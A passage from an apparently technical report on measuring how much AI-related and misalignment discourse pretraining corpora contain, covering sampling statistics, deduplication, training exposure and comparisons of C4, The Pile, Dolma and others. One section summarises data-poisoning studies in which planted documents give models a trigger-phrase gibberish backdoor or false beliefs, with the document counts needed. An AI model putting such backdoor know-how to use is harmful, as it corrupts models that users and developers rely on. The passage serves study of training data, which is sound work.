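prevalence = flagged share × precision + unflagged share × miss rate

The miss rate is the share of unflagged documents that belong to the category. It is easy to confuse with the share of the category that the labeller missed. In the audit of 10,000 documents, the labeller missed 20 of the 100 relevant documents, or 20%, but the miss rate was 20 of 9,820 unflagged documents, or 0.2%. The formula gives a prevalence of 1.8% × 44% + 98.2% × 0.2%, or about 1%.

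The auditor has people read random samples of the flagged and unflagged text, which gives the precision and the miss rate directly, without separate estimates of sensitivity or specificity.

The blocklist of Tice and colleagues, for example, has a flagged share of 9.3%, treated here as a share of documents. This example assumes that 5% of the flagged documents contain misalignment discourse, and that people read 3,000 random unflagged documents and find none that do. These two assumptions only illustrate the arithmetic and do not measure the list's real accuracy.

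- The flagged documents contribute 9.3% × 5% = 0.47% of the corpus.
- By the rule of three, the miss rate is at most 0.1%, so the unflagged documents could contribute up to 90.7% × 0.1% = 0.09%.

The prevalence would then be between 0.47% and 0.56%, if the precision is exactly right. The result depends heavily on the assumed precision:

| Assumed precision | From flagged documents | With the most the unflagged ones could add |
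|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.09% | 0.18% |
| 5% | 0.47% | 0.56% |
| 20% | 1.86% | 1.95% |

The auditor would also have to estimate the precision from a sample. If 20 of 400 flagged documents are relevant, the 95% interval for the precision runs from about 3% to 7.6%, so relevant flagged documents could make up 0.3% to 0.7% of the corpus. That is more uncertainty than the unflagged documents add. Reading 2,000 flagged documents and finding 100 relevant ones would narrow the range to about 0.38% to 0.55%.

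How to divide the reading between flagged and unflagged documents depends on the labeller. With a broad list like this one, the auditor should read many flagged documents to estimate the precision accurately. A narrow list would produce few false positives, but its miss rate would matter more. Even if the auditor found nothing relevant in a sample of 3,000 unflagged documents, the unflagged documents as a whole might still contain more relevant text than the list had found.

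The same approach works if the labeller is too expensive to run over the whole corpus. In two-phase sampling, the labeller first marks a large random sample, and people then read smaller samples of the documents it flagged and the documents it didn't. The flagged share is then also an estimate, but if the first phase covers a million documents, its sampling error is tiny compared with that of the samples people read.

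### Strata, weights and clusters

Splitting a corpus into flagged and unflagged documents is a simple case of stratified sampling. The auditor divides the corpus into groups, called strata, samples each one separately, and weights each result by that stratum's share of the corpus. The strata could be bands of a classifier's score, or sources such as books, forums and papers. The auditor can then read many more documents from a stratum likely to contain alignment-relevant text without inflating the overall estimate.

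Dobi and colleagues take this further by giving every item its own chance of selection, which rises with its number of views and with a risk score from an existing model. A small constant keeps that chance above zero, because an estimate cannot account for items that could never be drawn. They then divide each item's contribution by its chance of selection. If an auditor draws 1 in 100 high-scoring documents and 1 in 10,000 low-scoring ones, each relevant low-scoring document in the sample counts as much as 100 relevant high-scoring ones.

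A few such documents can dominate the estimate. Statisticians often describe the loss of precision by the effective sample size, which is the square of the sum of the weights divided by the sum of the squared weights. A sample of 1,000 documents with a weight of 100 and 100 documents with a weight of 10,000 has an effective sample size of only about 121. Dobi and colleagues therefore favour risky items only as much as needed to find enough violations, while keeping the effective sample size above a minimum. When the measured share suddenly jumps, they have experts check the items that influenced it most.

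Sampling whole websites creates a different problem, because pages from one site resemble each other. If a site publishes serial novels about robots, most of its pages may be relevant, and thirty of them tell an auditor little more than three would. A sample of this kind is called a cluster sample. Its effective size is roughly the number of pages divided by

1 + (pages per site − 1) × correlation within sites

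Suppose the 3,000 unflagged documents in the example came from 100 sites with 30 pages each, and the correlation was 0.2. The divisor is 6.8, so the sample is equivalent to about 440 independent pages. The rule of three gives an upper limit of about 0.7% for the miss rate, and the unflagged documents could contribute more to the total than the flagged ones. An auditor who draws individual documents at random from the whole corpus avoids this problem. But reading several pages per site helps with serial fiction, since the reader may learn in the first chapter that Vera is an AI.

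A labeller's errors also cluster. In *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026) found that false positives from their AI-text detectors clustered within websites, probably because page templates triggered them. Five hundred irrelevant pages from five sites would therefore give a poor estimate of specificity.

Resampling whole clusters is one way to include clustering in a confidence interval. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* does this for 82 scientific papers, each with many pairs of review comments. Each repetition draws 82 papers at random, allowing repeats, and calculates the flagged share among their pairs. It then draws new values for the sensitivity and specificity to reflect their uncertainty, and applies the Rogan–Gladen formula. The spread of the results over 10,000 repetitions gives a confidence interval that accounts for both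 the choice of papers and the judge's errors.

### Why error rates may not carry over to another corpus

Precision depends on the prevalence as well as on the labeller. A labeller with 90% sensitivity and 99% specificity has a precision of 8% when 0.1% of the documents are relevant, 48% when 1% are, and 91% when 10% are. Precision measured on LessWrong posts will therefore be far higher than precision on ordinary web pages, even if the labeller's sensitivity and specificity are the same on both.

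Sensitivity and specificity don't change with prevalence in this way, but values measured on one corpus apply to another only if the labeller makes the same kinds of errors at the same rates on both. Many labellers don't. Visokay and colleagues set their main detector to wrongly flag 1% of human-written text in benchmark collections. On Common Crawl pages from before 2022, when there was hardly any AI-written text, it flagged 4.5% of English pages and 28.5% of pages that mixed English with another language.

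Assuming the wrong false-positive rate can greatly change a corrected estimate. Suppose a category is absent from a corpus, and a labeller with an actual false-positive rate of 4.5% flags 4.5% of the corpus. An auditor who assumes a false-positive rate of 1% and a sensitivity of 90% would calculate a prevalence of (0.045 − 0.01) / (0.90 − 0.01), or 3.9%.

Visokay and colleagues measured the false-positive rate on real web pages using pages from a time when nearly every flag had to be wrong. No such period exists for fiction about hostile AI, which is older than the web, so an auditor of AI discourse needs people to label documents from the corpus under study. Dobi and colleagues sample their validation items with the same probabilities as the items they measure, partly because a judge may make more mistakes on high-risk content.

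### Prediction-powered inference

If people label a random sample of a corpus, machine labels on a much larger sample can make their estimate more precise. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, developed a general method for this that makes no assumptions about the model producing the labels. An invented example for AI discourse of every kind, which is much more common than misalignment discourse, shows how it works:

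1. A judge labels one million random documents and flags 4.0% of them.
2. People label another 2,000 random documents from the same corpus and mark 70, or 3.5%, as AI discourse.
3. The judge labels the same 2,000 documents and flags 90, or 4.5%.
4. On these documents, the judge's share was 1 percentage point higher than the people's. The auditor subtracts this from the 4.0% and gets 3.0%.

The human labels alone would have given an estimate of 3.5%. But the judge flagged a larger share of the small sample than of the large one, which suggests that the small sample happened to contain more AI discourse than usual. The method corrects for this. It also corrects for the judge flagging too many documents, because the comparison on the 2,000 documents measures that bias and removes it.

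Poor machine labels can make matters worse, since the comparison then adds more noise than the large sample takes away. *PPI++* (2023) solves this with a tuning number, λ, that sets how much the machine labels count:

estimate = human share + λ × (judge's share of the large sample − judge's share of the small sample)

Setting λ = 1 gives the original method, and λ = 0 gives the estimate from the human labels alone. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) notes that the estimate is unbiased for any fixed λ, and that a suitable λ makes it at least as precise as the human labels alone. In the example, if 65 documents carry both a human mark and a flag, the best λ is about 0.72. The estimate is then 3.5 + 0.72 × (4.0 − 4.5), or about 3.1%. Its standard error is 0.24 percentage points, compared with 0.41 for the human labels alone, so adding the judge's labels improves precision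 about as much as having people read 3,900 more documents.

The gain is much smaller for rare categories. With the labeller from the first example (0.1% prevalence, 90% sensitivity, 99% specificity), 10,000 human labels would give only about the precision of 10,800 human labels alone, because almost all the labeller's flags are false. If its specificity were 99.99%, they would give about the precision of 50,000. For misalignment discourse, an auditor without such an accurate labeller would do better to have people read separate samples of the flagged and unflagged documents.

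All these methods assume that the human labels are correct. If the readers share a mistake, such as counting every news report about a faulty medical program as misalignment discourse, more machine labelling will not correct it.

### What an estimate has to report

Two auditors can publish very different figures for the same corpus without either having made a mistake. Before anyone can compare an estimate with another one, its author has to report the following:

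| Item | What a reader needs it for |
|---|---|
| Corpus, version and any earlier filtering | C4 with and without its word filter gives very different toxicity figures |
| Unit: documents or tokens | Toxic documents tend to be long, so their share of tokens is higher |
| Written definition, with borderline examples | Including warnings about AI or excluding them can change the total severalfold |
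| Tool, version, prompt and cut-off | Changing the cut-off alone can multiply the flagged share |
| How the tool handled long documents | Flagging a document for any one sentence inflates the share |
| Flagged share before correction | Others can then apply better error rates later |
| How the auditor drew each sample, and from how many sites | Thousands of pages may be worth only a few hundred |
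| Counts behind each error rate, and where the test documents came from | A specificity from 32 cases differs from one based on 10,000, even if both are 97% |
| Number of readers, their agreement, and the share with ambiguous texts counted as "no" and as "yes" | Readers can agree on a total while marking different documents |
| Corrected prevalence, with an interval that includes the uncertainty in the error rates | An interval based only on the size of the corpus sample is too narrow |

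## Counting by document, token, duplicate and training exposure

Even with a perfect labeller, an auditor has to decide what to count. The same texts can make up 2% of a corpus's documents and 25% of its tokens, and an essay that twenty websites have copied can count once or twenty times. The number of copies in the corpus also doesn't determine how often a model trains on the essay, because developers use only part of some sources and repeat others.

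### One corpus, three shares

Suppose a corpus has 1,000 documents, and 20 of them are about AI systems that turn on people.

| Kind of document | Documents | Tokens each | Tokens in total | Occurrences of "rogue AI" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pages on other subjects | 980 | 500 | 490,000 | 0 |
| Forum posts | 16 | 250 | 4,000 | 16 |
| Essays | 3 | 12,000 | 36,000 | 60 |
| Novel | 1 | 120,000 | 120,000 | 24 |
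| Total | 1,000 | | 650,000 | 100 |

The relevant texts are 2% of the documents but 24.6% of the tokens. A search for "rogue AI" alone finds 100 matches, which at two tokens each are 0.03% of the corpus's tokens. The unit also affects which kind of text seems to matter most. Forum posts are 80% of the relevant documents, the essays contain 60% of the matches, and the novel contains 75% of the relevant tokens.

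The first two shares differ because the relevant documents are longer than average:

token share = document share × (average length of relevant documents / average length of all documents)

Here 2% of documents are relevant. They average 8,000 tokens, and documents across the whole corpus average 650, so the relevant share of tokens is 2% × 8,000 / 650, or 24.6%.

Document lengths vary widely between corpora. *What's In My Big Data?* reports a median of 227 tokens per document in C4 and 4,582 in peS2o, a collection of academic papers. If alignment papers of that length were mixed into C4, their share of the tokens would be roughly ten times their share of the documents, since C4's average document has about 420 tokens. Website rankings also depend on whether pages or tokens are counted. The *New York Times* supplies more of C4's pages than any other site, but Google's patent search supplies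 more of its tokens.

Token shares are also harder to estimate from a sample, because a few long documents can dominate them. Without the novel, the token share in the example falls from 24.6% to 7.5%, while the document share falls only from 2% to 1.9%. An auditor can avoid this by drawing random positions in the corpus and having reviewers judge the passage around each one, so that long documents come up in proportion to their length. However, the reviewers then judge each passage without the rest of the text.

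Tokens are the better unit for questions about training, because training adjusts the model according to its prediction of each token. But a token count still depends on how the auditor labelled the documents. If only one chapter of a 120,000-token novel involves a hostile AI, counting every token in the novel overstates the amount of misalignment discourse.

### Exact and near-duplicates

The web contains many duplicate documents, and most developers remove some of them before training. To find exact duplicates, a program computes a hash of each document, a short code that depends on the whole text. Identical documents always have the same hash, and different ones almost never do. *What's In My Big Data?* used this method on ten corpora. The last column below is calculated from its counts.

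| Corpus | Documents with at least one exact copy | Distinct texts among them | Documents that would go if one copy of each text stayed |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Pile | 138.7 million (66%) | 64.6 million | 74.1 million (35%) |
| RedPajama (first version) | 459.5 million (49%) | 218.9 million | 240.7 million (26%) |
| OSCAR | 164.7 million (38%) | 19.9 million | 144.8 million (34%) |
| C4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

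A duplicate rate is easy to misread. In The Pile, 66% of documents have a copy, but removing the extra copies would delete only 35% of the corpus's documents. Much of this duplication is deliberate, since The Pile's makers repeated the sources they considered best. The duplicates in OSCAR, a corpus built from Common Crawl, are mostly website boilerplate, including 1.8 million copies of a notice that users must register in order to log in. These figures date from 2023 and are now mainly of historical interest.

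A single changed word gives a document a different hash, so exact matching misses a news report that two websites published under different headlines. Many developers therefore also use MinHash, which finds documents that are nearly the same:

1. The program splits each document into overlapping runs of a few words.
2. It computes a hash for every run and keeps only the smallest ones, for example the smallest 100. These form the document's signature.
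3. It sorts the signatures into groups that are likely to match, so that it doesn't have to compare every pair of documents.
4. Within each group, it uses the overlap between two signatures to estimate how similar the documents are.
5. It links the documents that pass a cut-off and keeps one from each linked set.

The similarity in step 4 is the Jaccard index, the number of runs that two documents share divided by the number of distinct runs in both. "The robot lied to the crew" and "the robot lied to the captain" share three of their five distinct three-word runs, so their similarity is 0.6. The signatures are enough to estimate it because hashing puts the runs in an effectively random order, so the smallest hashes are a random sample of the runs.

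Cut-offs for near-duplicates differ between projects. Meta's *OPT* (2022) used a similarity cut-off of 0.95. *Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better* (2021) treated two documents as duplicates if MinHash matched them and they were more than 80% alike on a second measure that compares the whole sequence of words. It found clusters of near-duplicates in C4, a corpus with no exact duplicates. Some near-duplicates come from templates, such as a phone-lookup site in C4 with a nearly identical page for each number (*What's In My Big Data?*).

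Other methods remove only the repeated passages from each document, and they can find a very different amount of duplication. *The BigScience ROOTS Corpus* (2023) reports that a method similar to MinHash marked about 0.7% of the documents in its OSCAR data as near-duplicates. A search for long shared passages, which the developers used for documents longer than 6,000 characters, found that about 22% of the data by bytes was duplicated.

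Removing duplicates can raise or lower a category's share. If ten of the sixteen forum posts in the invented corpus were copies of one post, removing the nine extra copies would cut the document share from 2% to 1.1%. The token share would hardly change, at 24.4%, because the posts are short. If none of OSCAR's extra copies were about AI, removing them would raise the share of documents about AI by half.

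Deduplication can also change which sources seem to contain the relevant text. *In-Context Learning with Many Demonstration Examples* (2023) describes a pipeline that used a fixed priority order to keep the highest-ranked documents from each set of near-duplicates. If an essay on AI risk appeared on both a forum and a news site, a rule like this could remove the forum's copy from the count.

### When copies should count

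An auditor studying what people write about AI should count each text once, because otherwise a single popular essay could look like a widespread opinion. To measure what a model trained on, the auditor should instead count every copy left in the training data.

There is good evidence that repeating a text in the training data helps a model memorise it, meaning that the model can reproduce the text. *A Survey on Data Selection for Language Models* (2024) cites two studies that found a direct relationship between repetition and memorisation. The relationship is stronger in larger models. In *Hubble*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) ran a controlled test. They inserted book passages, invented biographies, test questions and other texts into a filtered part of DCLM, each between 0 and 256 times, and trained models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters on the result. The models memorised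 texts better when there were more copies, and the larger model needed fewer copies to memorise them.

Memorising a text is different from learning a general tendency from it, and the same experiments suggest that variety matters as well as repetition. Wei and colleagues trained some models on differently worded versions of each biography instead of exact copies. With many versions, the 8-billion-parameter model was better at recalling personal details from just a name than the model trained on exact copies. Rewording didn't always help, since a model trained on paraphrased exam questions still couldn't answer the originals. Models trained on exact copies of questions in one format sometimes did worse on those questions in another format than on questions they had never seen.

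For a claim about how a model portrays AI, fifty different stories about treacherous computers are probably not equivalent to fifty copies of one story. An auditor should report the number of distinct texts as well as the number of copies. The duplicate rate of the whole corpus can't replace these counts, because most of the duplicates may be unrelated texts such as registration notices and plant catalogues.

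Some repetition may also be a sign of quality. *LLM360 K2* (2025) points out that people repost articles they think highly of, though templates are also repeated and Common Crawl captures the same page at different times. It cites a FineWeb finding that training can be less efficient on a globally deduplicated corpus than on a locally deduplicated one. If a developer removes duplicates only within each snapshot, an essay that has stayed online for years can appear in the training data dozens of times.

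### From a text in a corpus to exposures in training

Exposure is the number of times a model trains on a text, and how many tokens that comes to. Several decisions between the corpus and the finished model affect it:

- *Sampling.* Many models train on only part of a corpus. The index that Altemir Mariñas and colleagues built covers 8.6 trillion tokens, but the first phase of training for Apertus used only about 5 trillion tokens from the same datasets. A phrase that occurs 1,000 times in the index would occur about 580 times in that phase if the developers had sampled evenly.
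- *Mixture weights.* Developers decide how much of the training text comes from each source. According to the *Index SLM Technical Report* (2026), books, encyclopaedias, academic papers and science material made up about 10% of the 2.8 trillion tokens on which the developers trained Index-1.9B, a small Chinese and English model.
- *Overlapping sources.* A Wikipedia article may be in a corpus once as part of Wikipedia and again as a page from Common Crawl.
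- *Quality-based upsampling.* Developers may put back copies of good pages, up to eight of them in FineWeb-2-HQ, a part of the Apertus data.
- *Later stages.* Midtraining and post-training add text, and developers may repeat a small dataset several times.

If a developer draws text from each source at random, the expected number of exposures is

expected exposures = sum over sources and stages of [copies in the source × (tokens drawn from the source / tokens in the source)]

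In an invented example, a 3,000-token essay about AI deception appears 20 times in a web corpus, because 20 snapshots captured it, and once in a small curated collection of essays and books. The developer trains on 2 trillion tokens, 90% from the web corpus and 10% from the collection. In midtraining, the developer then draws 10 billion tokens from a selection that also includes the essay.

| Stage and source | Copies | Tokens in the source | Tokens drawn | Expected exposures |
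|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining, web | 20 | 15 trillion | 1.8 trillion | 2.4 |
| Pretraining, curated collection | 1 | 50 billion | 200 billion | 4.0 |
| Midtraining, curated selection | 1 | 20 billion | 10 billion | 0.5 |
| Total | | | | 6.9 |

The model trains on the essay about seven times, for a total of 20,700 tokens. The single curated copy contributes more than all 20 web copies combined, because the developer goes through the curated collection four times but uses only 12% of the web corpus. The web contribution is an average. If each web copy has an independent 12% chance of selection, there is about an 8% chance (0.88^20) that the developer selects none of them.

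To estimate exposure to a whole category, the auditor can multiply the category's token share in each source by the number of tokens drawn from that source, then add the results. If misalignment discourse makes up 0.05% of the web corpus and 1% of the curated collection, the model in this example trains on 0.9 billion such tokens from the web and 2 billion from the collection. Together they are 0.145% of the training text, almost three times what an audit of the web corpus alone would give. Curated collections often contain books and papers, so they may well have a larger share of fiction and alignment research than web pages do.

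Two texts with the same number of exposures may still have different effects, depending on when in training they appear. Wei and colleagues trained models with 1 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens and varied when the inserted texts appeared. When the texts appeared only in the first quarter of the run, the model had not memorised them by the end of training. When they appeared only in the last quarter, it had memorised more than when they were spread over the whole run. This matters because developers often save their preferred material for the end. Index-1.9B's developers, for example, raised the share of books and papers late in pretraining, and a developer who inserts synthetic documents about AI can do the same.

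### Share or absolute number

An auditor can report exposure as a share of the training text or as an absolute amount. For the Apertus data, Altemir Mariñas and colleagues chose absolute counts because these are linked to memorisation. The main evidence in the debate over which measure to use now comes from two studies of data poisoning, in which an attacker plants documents to change a model's behaviour.

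In *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained models with 604 million to 7 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens each, mostly from Dolma. They replaced 0.1% of the tokens with planted text and then post-trained the models as chatbots. Three of the four planted behaviours were still measurable after post-training. The simplest, answering with gibberish when a certain phrase appeared, persisted even when the planted text was only 0.001% of the tokens. The results are usually quoted as percentages, but every model trained on the same amount of text, so the experiment can't show whether persistence depended on the share of planted tokens or their number.

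In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters, giving larger models proportionally more ordinary text. They planted 100, 250 or 500 documents in the training data that taught the models to respond with gibberish. The attack failed with 100 documents, but with 250 it worked about equally well at every model size, although those documents made up 0.0035% of the tokens for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest.

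The two studies agree reasonably well when their results are expressed in tokens. In Zhang and colleagues' experiments, 0.001% was 1 million tokens, and the next lower rate, 100,000 tokens, had no clear effect. Souly and colleagues planted 250 documents, or about 420,000 tokens, and 100 documents, or about 170,000. So in both studies, the minimum for this behaviour was between 100,000 and 1 million tokens.

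*Hubble*, in contrast, suggests that ordinary text does dilute inserted texts. Wei and colleagues put the same texts into corpora of 100 billion and 500 billion tokens, and a model of the same size memorised them less well when trained on the larger corpus. The poisoning study may have found otherwise because it mostly increased model size together with the amount of data, and larger models learn from fewer examples, which could offset the dilution. Souly and colleagues did train their two smaller models on half and double the usual amount of text, with similar results, but that range is narrower than the fivefold difference in *Hubble*.

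The two studies also measured different things. Almost nothing else in the corpus interferes with learning a gibberish response to a rare phrase, because the phrase hardly occurs in ordinary text, whereas billions of similar sentences interfere with learning a biography or a book passage.

Text about AI is probably more like the biographies in this respect. A corpus contains many portrayals of AI systems, including helpful robots and software manuals, and all of them influence how a model continues "the AI decided to". The amount of misalignment discourse relative to other text about AI may therefore matter more than its absolute amount. This is only a plausible inference, since neither poisoning study varied the mix of competing texts on a broad theme.

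The closest either study comes to a broad theme is an experiment by Zhang and colleagues that needed no trigger phrase. They planted conversations that favoured one product over another or stated a false fact, such as that California is larger than Texas. After post-training, models of every size leaned towards the planted answers on questions that had not been in the training data. But each belief was a single comparison, whereas a hostile disposition would have to show up in many different situations. The 100 comparisons also made up 0.1% of the training text, or about a million tokens each if they had equal shares.

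More complex behaviour also seems to need more text. In the same study, the planted behaviour that failed was complying with harmful requests. The models couldn't produce coherent harmful answers even before safety training, and Zhang and colleagues suggest that such answers may require a higher rate of planted text. Souly and colleagues leave open whether complex behaviours require more examples, and they found that further training on clean text gradually weakened a planted behaviour. So 250 documents is not a threshold above which stories about hostile AI would make a model hostile.

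Developers' options depend on whether the share or the number of tokens matters. If a fixed amount of text were enough, adding ordinary text to a corpus would not help, and neither would removing half of the misalignment discourse. A corpus of 15 trillion tokens with only 0.01% misalignment discourse would still contain 1.5 billion tokens of it, more than 3,000 times as much as the planted text that produced gibberish. If the share matters, both measures could help. The two ways of counting can also rank corpora differently. A corpus of 1 trillion tokens with 0.1% misalignment discourse has a larger share than a corpus of 10 trillion tokens with 0.02%, but it contains 1 billion tokens of the discourse and the larger corpus contains 2 billion. Until there is better evidence on diffuse themes, an auditor should report both figures, along with misalignment discourse as a share of all text about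 AI.

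## AI-related text in C4, The Pile, RedPajama, Dolma and FineWeb

There seem to be no published estimates of how much fiction about AI, writing on AI risk or text from AI-safety websites these five corpora contain. The nearest figure is the 9.30% flagged by Tice and colleagues' blocklist, but it comes from a different corpus, DCLM, and covers all AI-related text. We can still make some predictions from how each corpus was built, and most of them can be tested with public data.

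Filtering a corpus doesn't necessarily lower a category's share. The effect depends on whether the category loses more or less than everything else:

share after filtering = share before × (fraction of the category's tokens kept / fraction of all tokens kept)

Dodge and colleagues count 1.4 trillion tokens of English text in the crawl behind C4 and 156 billion in C4 itself, so the filters kept 11%. If the filters kept 20% of the tokens in essays about AI, the essays' share of C4 would be 1.8 times their share of the raw crawl. If the filters kept 5%, the essays' share of C4 would be less than half their share of the crawl.

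### C4

C4 comes from a single crawl in April 2019, more than three years before ChatGPT. Dodge and colleagues checked when the Internet Archive first saved a sample of a million C4 URLs, and estimated that 92% of the pages date from 2011 to 2019, though the archive had only about 65% of C4's URLs. Most of C4's text about AI should therefore concern the AI of that decade, such as self-driving cars, voice assistants and programs that play Go. It should also be largely American, since 51.3% of the pages in another sample were hosted in the United States. India hosted only 3.4% as many pages as the United States.

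C4's filters deleted lines that had fewer than three words or didn't end in a punctuation mark, then dropped documents with fewer than five sentences. These rules should remove most short forum comments and pasted chats but leave essays and news reports largely intact.

They also dropped every document that contained a word from the Bad Words list. Dodge and colleagues rebuilt C4 without this step, which makes its effect measurable:

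| | Documents | Tokens | Tokens per document |
|---|---|---|---|
| C4 without the word list | 395 million | 198 billion | 500 |
| Removed by the word list | 30 million | 42 billion | 1,400 |
| C4 | 365 million | 156 billion | 430 |

C4's blocklist removed 8% of the documents but 21% of the tokens, since long texts are more likely to contain a listed word. Much of the removed text was harmless. Dodge and colleagues grouped 100,000 of the removed documents by vocabulary, and only 31% fell into groups that were largely sexual. Others were about medicine, science, law or politics. C4 has probably lost a good deal of long fiction, including stories about AI, since few novels avoid every word on the list.

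Some novels may have survived in C4. The Washington Post (2023), which analysed C4 with help from the Allen Institute, found that the subscription library Scribd supplies more tokens than any site except Google's patent search and Wikipedia. It ranked b-ok.org, a market for pirated e-books, 190th, and found at least 27 other sites that the US government had identified as markets for piracy and counterfeits. But a site's token count doesn't show whether the crawler saved whole books or only catalogue descriptions.

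An auditor also has to check which version of C4 a figure refers to. *A Survey of Large Language Models* (2023) lists five variants, including one made to resemble a news collection and another made to resemble WebText, GPT-2's training data. The share of text about AI could easily differ between them.

### The Pile

Gao and colleagues took less than a fifth of The Pile's training mix from Common Crawl and chose many of the other sources for their quality or variety. Several of those sources should contain more AI-related text than ordinary web pages. The shares below are Gao and colleagues' figures for the training version, measured in bytes. The last column is a prediction.

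| Component | Share | AI-related text to expect |
|---|---|---|
| Books3 | 12.1% | Modern novels and popular books on AI |
| OpenWebText2 | 10.0% | News and essays that Reddit users linked to, up to 2020 |
| ArXiv | 9.0% | Machine-learning papers and some alignment research |
| Project Gutenberg | 2.2% | A few forerunners from before 1919 |
| OpenSubtitles | 1.6% | Dialogue from films and television, robots included |
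| BookCorpus2 | 0.8% | Novels by unpublished authors |
| Hacker News | 0.6% | Arguments about AI among programmers |
| PhilPapers | 0.4% | Philosophy of mind and machine ethics |

The forerunners could include Samuel Butler's *Erewhon* (1872), whose characters destroy their machines for fear that these will come to dominate humans.

Gao and colleagues measured whether the Pile's components cover different subjects by fitting a topic model, which finds groups of words that tend to occur together, to each one. The Common Crawl topics largely lacked programming, logic, physics and law, which other components covered. This supports the idea that the mix of sources matters, but 16 topics per component are too few to show anything about a subject as narrow as AI risk.

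Books probably make the largest difference between the corpora in AI-related fiction. The Pile's three book collections make up 15% of its training mix. If 1% of their text were about hostile AI, they would add 0.15 percentage points to The Pile's share of such text. If Dolma's books are as long on average as The Pile's Gutenberg texts, they total about 6.7 billion tokens, or 0.2% of the corpus. At the same 1% rate they would add only 0.002 points, and even that rate is unlikely because Dolma's books are so old.

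This prediction may be difficult to check. Kandpal, Lester and colleagues (2025) note in *The Common Pile v0.1* that The Pile has already been subject to copyright takedowns, and a copy without Books3 would lack most of The Pile's modern fiction.

The Common Pile, 8 terabytes of public domain and openly licensed text, gives an idea of how strict attention to copyright changes the mix of text in a corpus. Most of its older books date from before 1929, and it excludes Hacker News comments and text generated by language models because the licences were doubtful. But it includes the abstract of every paper on arXiv, over 2.4 million in all, whatever the licence of the paper itself. It should therefore contain very little modern fiction about AI and a fair amount of technical writing about it.

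### RedPajama, Dolma and FineWeb

*Multilingual Large Language Models* (2024) describes RedPajama's first corpus as mostly text from Common Crawl and C4, with smaller amounts from code, books, papers and Wikipedia. The portion from C4 is missing the same text that C4 is. Since Books3 was withdrawn, the corpus's books have been mostly old, so it should contain little fiction about AI for its size.

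The second RedPajama corpus is mostly unfiltered. According to *Datasets for Large Language Models* (2024), its makers processed the pages with CCNet, software that scores them by how closely they resemble Wikipedia. The amount of text about AI that a model is trained on therefore depends on which pages its developer keeps, and keeping only the most Wikipedia-like pages will probably remove stories and forum posts.

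An experiment by Gao and colleagues gives some indirect evidence of this. They trained models of the same size on 40 gigabytes of either raw English Common Crawl or CC-100, which had gone through such a filter. They then measured how many bits per byte each model needed to predict text from The Pile's components, with fewer bits meaning better prediction.

| Test text | Trained on raw Common Crawl | Trained on CC-100 |
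|---|---|---|
| ArXiv | 1.26 | 1.82 |
| PhilPapers | 1.21 | 1.43 |
| Hacker News | 1.23 | 1.44 |
| Books3 | 1.14 | 1.23 |

The model trained on the filtered text did worse on all four, but better on two standard language tests. Gao and colleagues suspect that the filter discarded pages that were either too different from Wikipedia or too similar to it. An auditor would expect to find much of the AI-related text in papers, philosophy, programmers' forums and novels, so this kind of filter may well lower its share. The experiment doesn't measure that directly, and CC-100 and the raw sample may have differed in other ways.

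Dolma's Reddit posts should add arguments and speculation about AI, and its academic papers should add technical work. Its successor, Dolma 3, was built for newer models and draws on later crawls, so an estimate for the original Dolma wouldn't carry over to it.

FineWeb should have the most writing about AI as a share of its web text, because its latest snapshots postdate ChatGPT and its developers keep adding new ones. They removed duplicates only within each snapshot, which gives essays that stay online for years more weight than news reports that soon disappear. Their other filters, which removed list-like pages and pages with repeated lines or faulty line breaks, should hardly affect essays or stories. FineWeb-Edu, a subset selected for educational content, probably keeps tutorials on neural networks and excludes robot stories.

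### The predictions together

The table ranks the corpora by reasoning alone, and refers to shares of tokens. Nobody has measured any of these entries.

| Corpus | Fiction about AI | Non-fiction about AI and its risks |
|---|---|---|
| C4 | Low, because the word list removes long texts | Low, and mostly news from before 2019 |
| The Pile | Highest, from books and subtitles | Moderate, with many technical papers up to 2020 |
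| RedPajama, first corpus | Low without Books3 | Low to moderate |
| RedPajama, second corpus | Depends on the user's filters | Depends on the user's filters |
| Dolma | Low, as its books are old | Moderate, from Reddit and papers |
| FineWeb | Moderate, from stories on the web | Highest, because of its recent crawls |

Some of these could easily be wrong. For instance, web serials and fan fiction may contain more stories about AI than Books3 does, in which case FineWeb could rank above The Pile in both columns.

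The rows are also not independent, because the corpora share text. *Multilingual Large Language Models* points out that CulturaX, a corpus in 167 languages, comes from the multilingual version of C4 and from OSCAR, so the three overlap heavily. Zyda merges C4 with two other web collections and a set of papers. If auditors found similar shares of AI-related text in all of these corpora, that would be partly because they had counted the same pages more than once.

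### Counts by website and by word

The Post's analysis of C4 is the most detailed published count by website. Its reporters started with the 1,000 largest domains, but these held only 8% of the tokens, as they explain in Storybench's *How The Washington Post uncovered the sources*. They then obtained all 15.7 million domains, merged mobile and language versions of the same site, and used data from the web analytics company Similarweb to categorise about two-thirds of the resulting domains. Business sites had 16% of the categorised tokens, technology sites 15% and personal blogs 3.8%.

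No category covers AI, and the article names no AI-safety site. A site-level category would be a poor measure anyway, since newspapers and blogs on other subjects also publish articles about AI. The uncategorised third may matter too. Most of those sites had gone offline by 2023, and they probably include a disproportionate share of small hobby sites with amateur fiction.

The Post also published a tool that gave any domain's rank and number of tokens. The programmer Simon Willison reports in *Inside the secret list of websites that make AI chatbots sound smart* that his blog ranked 106,649th, with 189,767 tokens, or 0.0001% of C4. That is large for C4, where the median domain has 964 tokens and only one in a hundred has more than about 137,000, according to *What's In My Big Data?*.

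A hundred AI-safety sites the size of Willison's blog would hold 19 million tokens, about 0.01% of C4. LessWrong and similar sites seem to have no published rank, though finding one should take a minute if the data behind the tool is still available. The reporters stored the domains in files by their first three letters, so an auditor looking for LessWrong would need only the "les" file.

The Post also searched C4 for individual words and found over 72,000 uses of "swastika", although the word is on the Bad Words list. It could have searched for "superintelligence" just as easily, but it didn't publish a count for that word.

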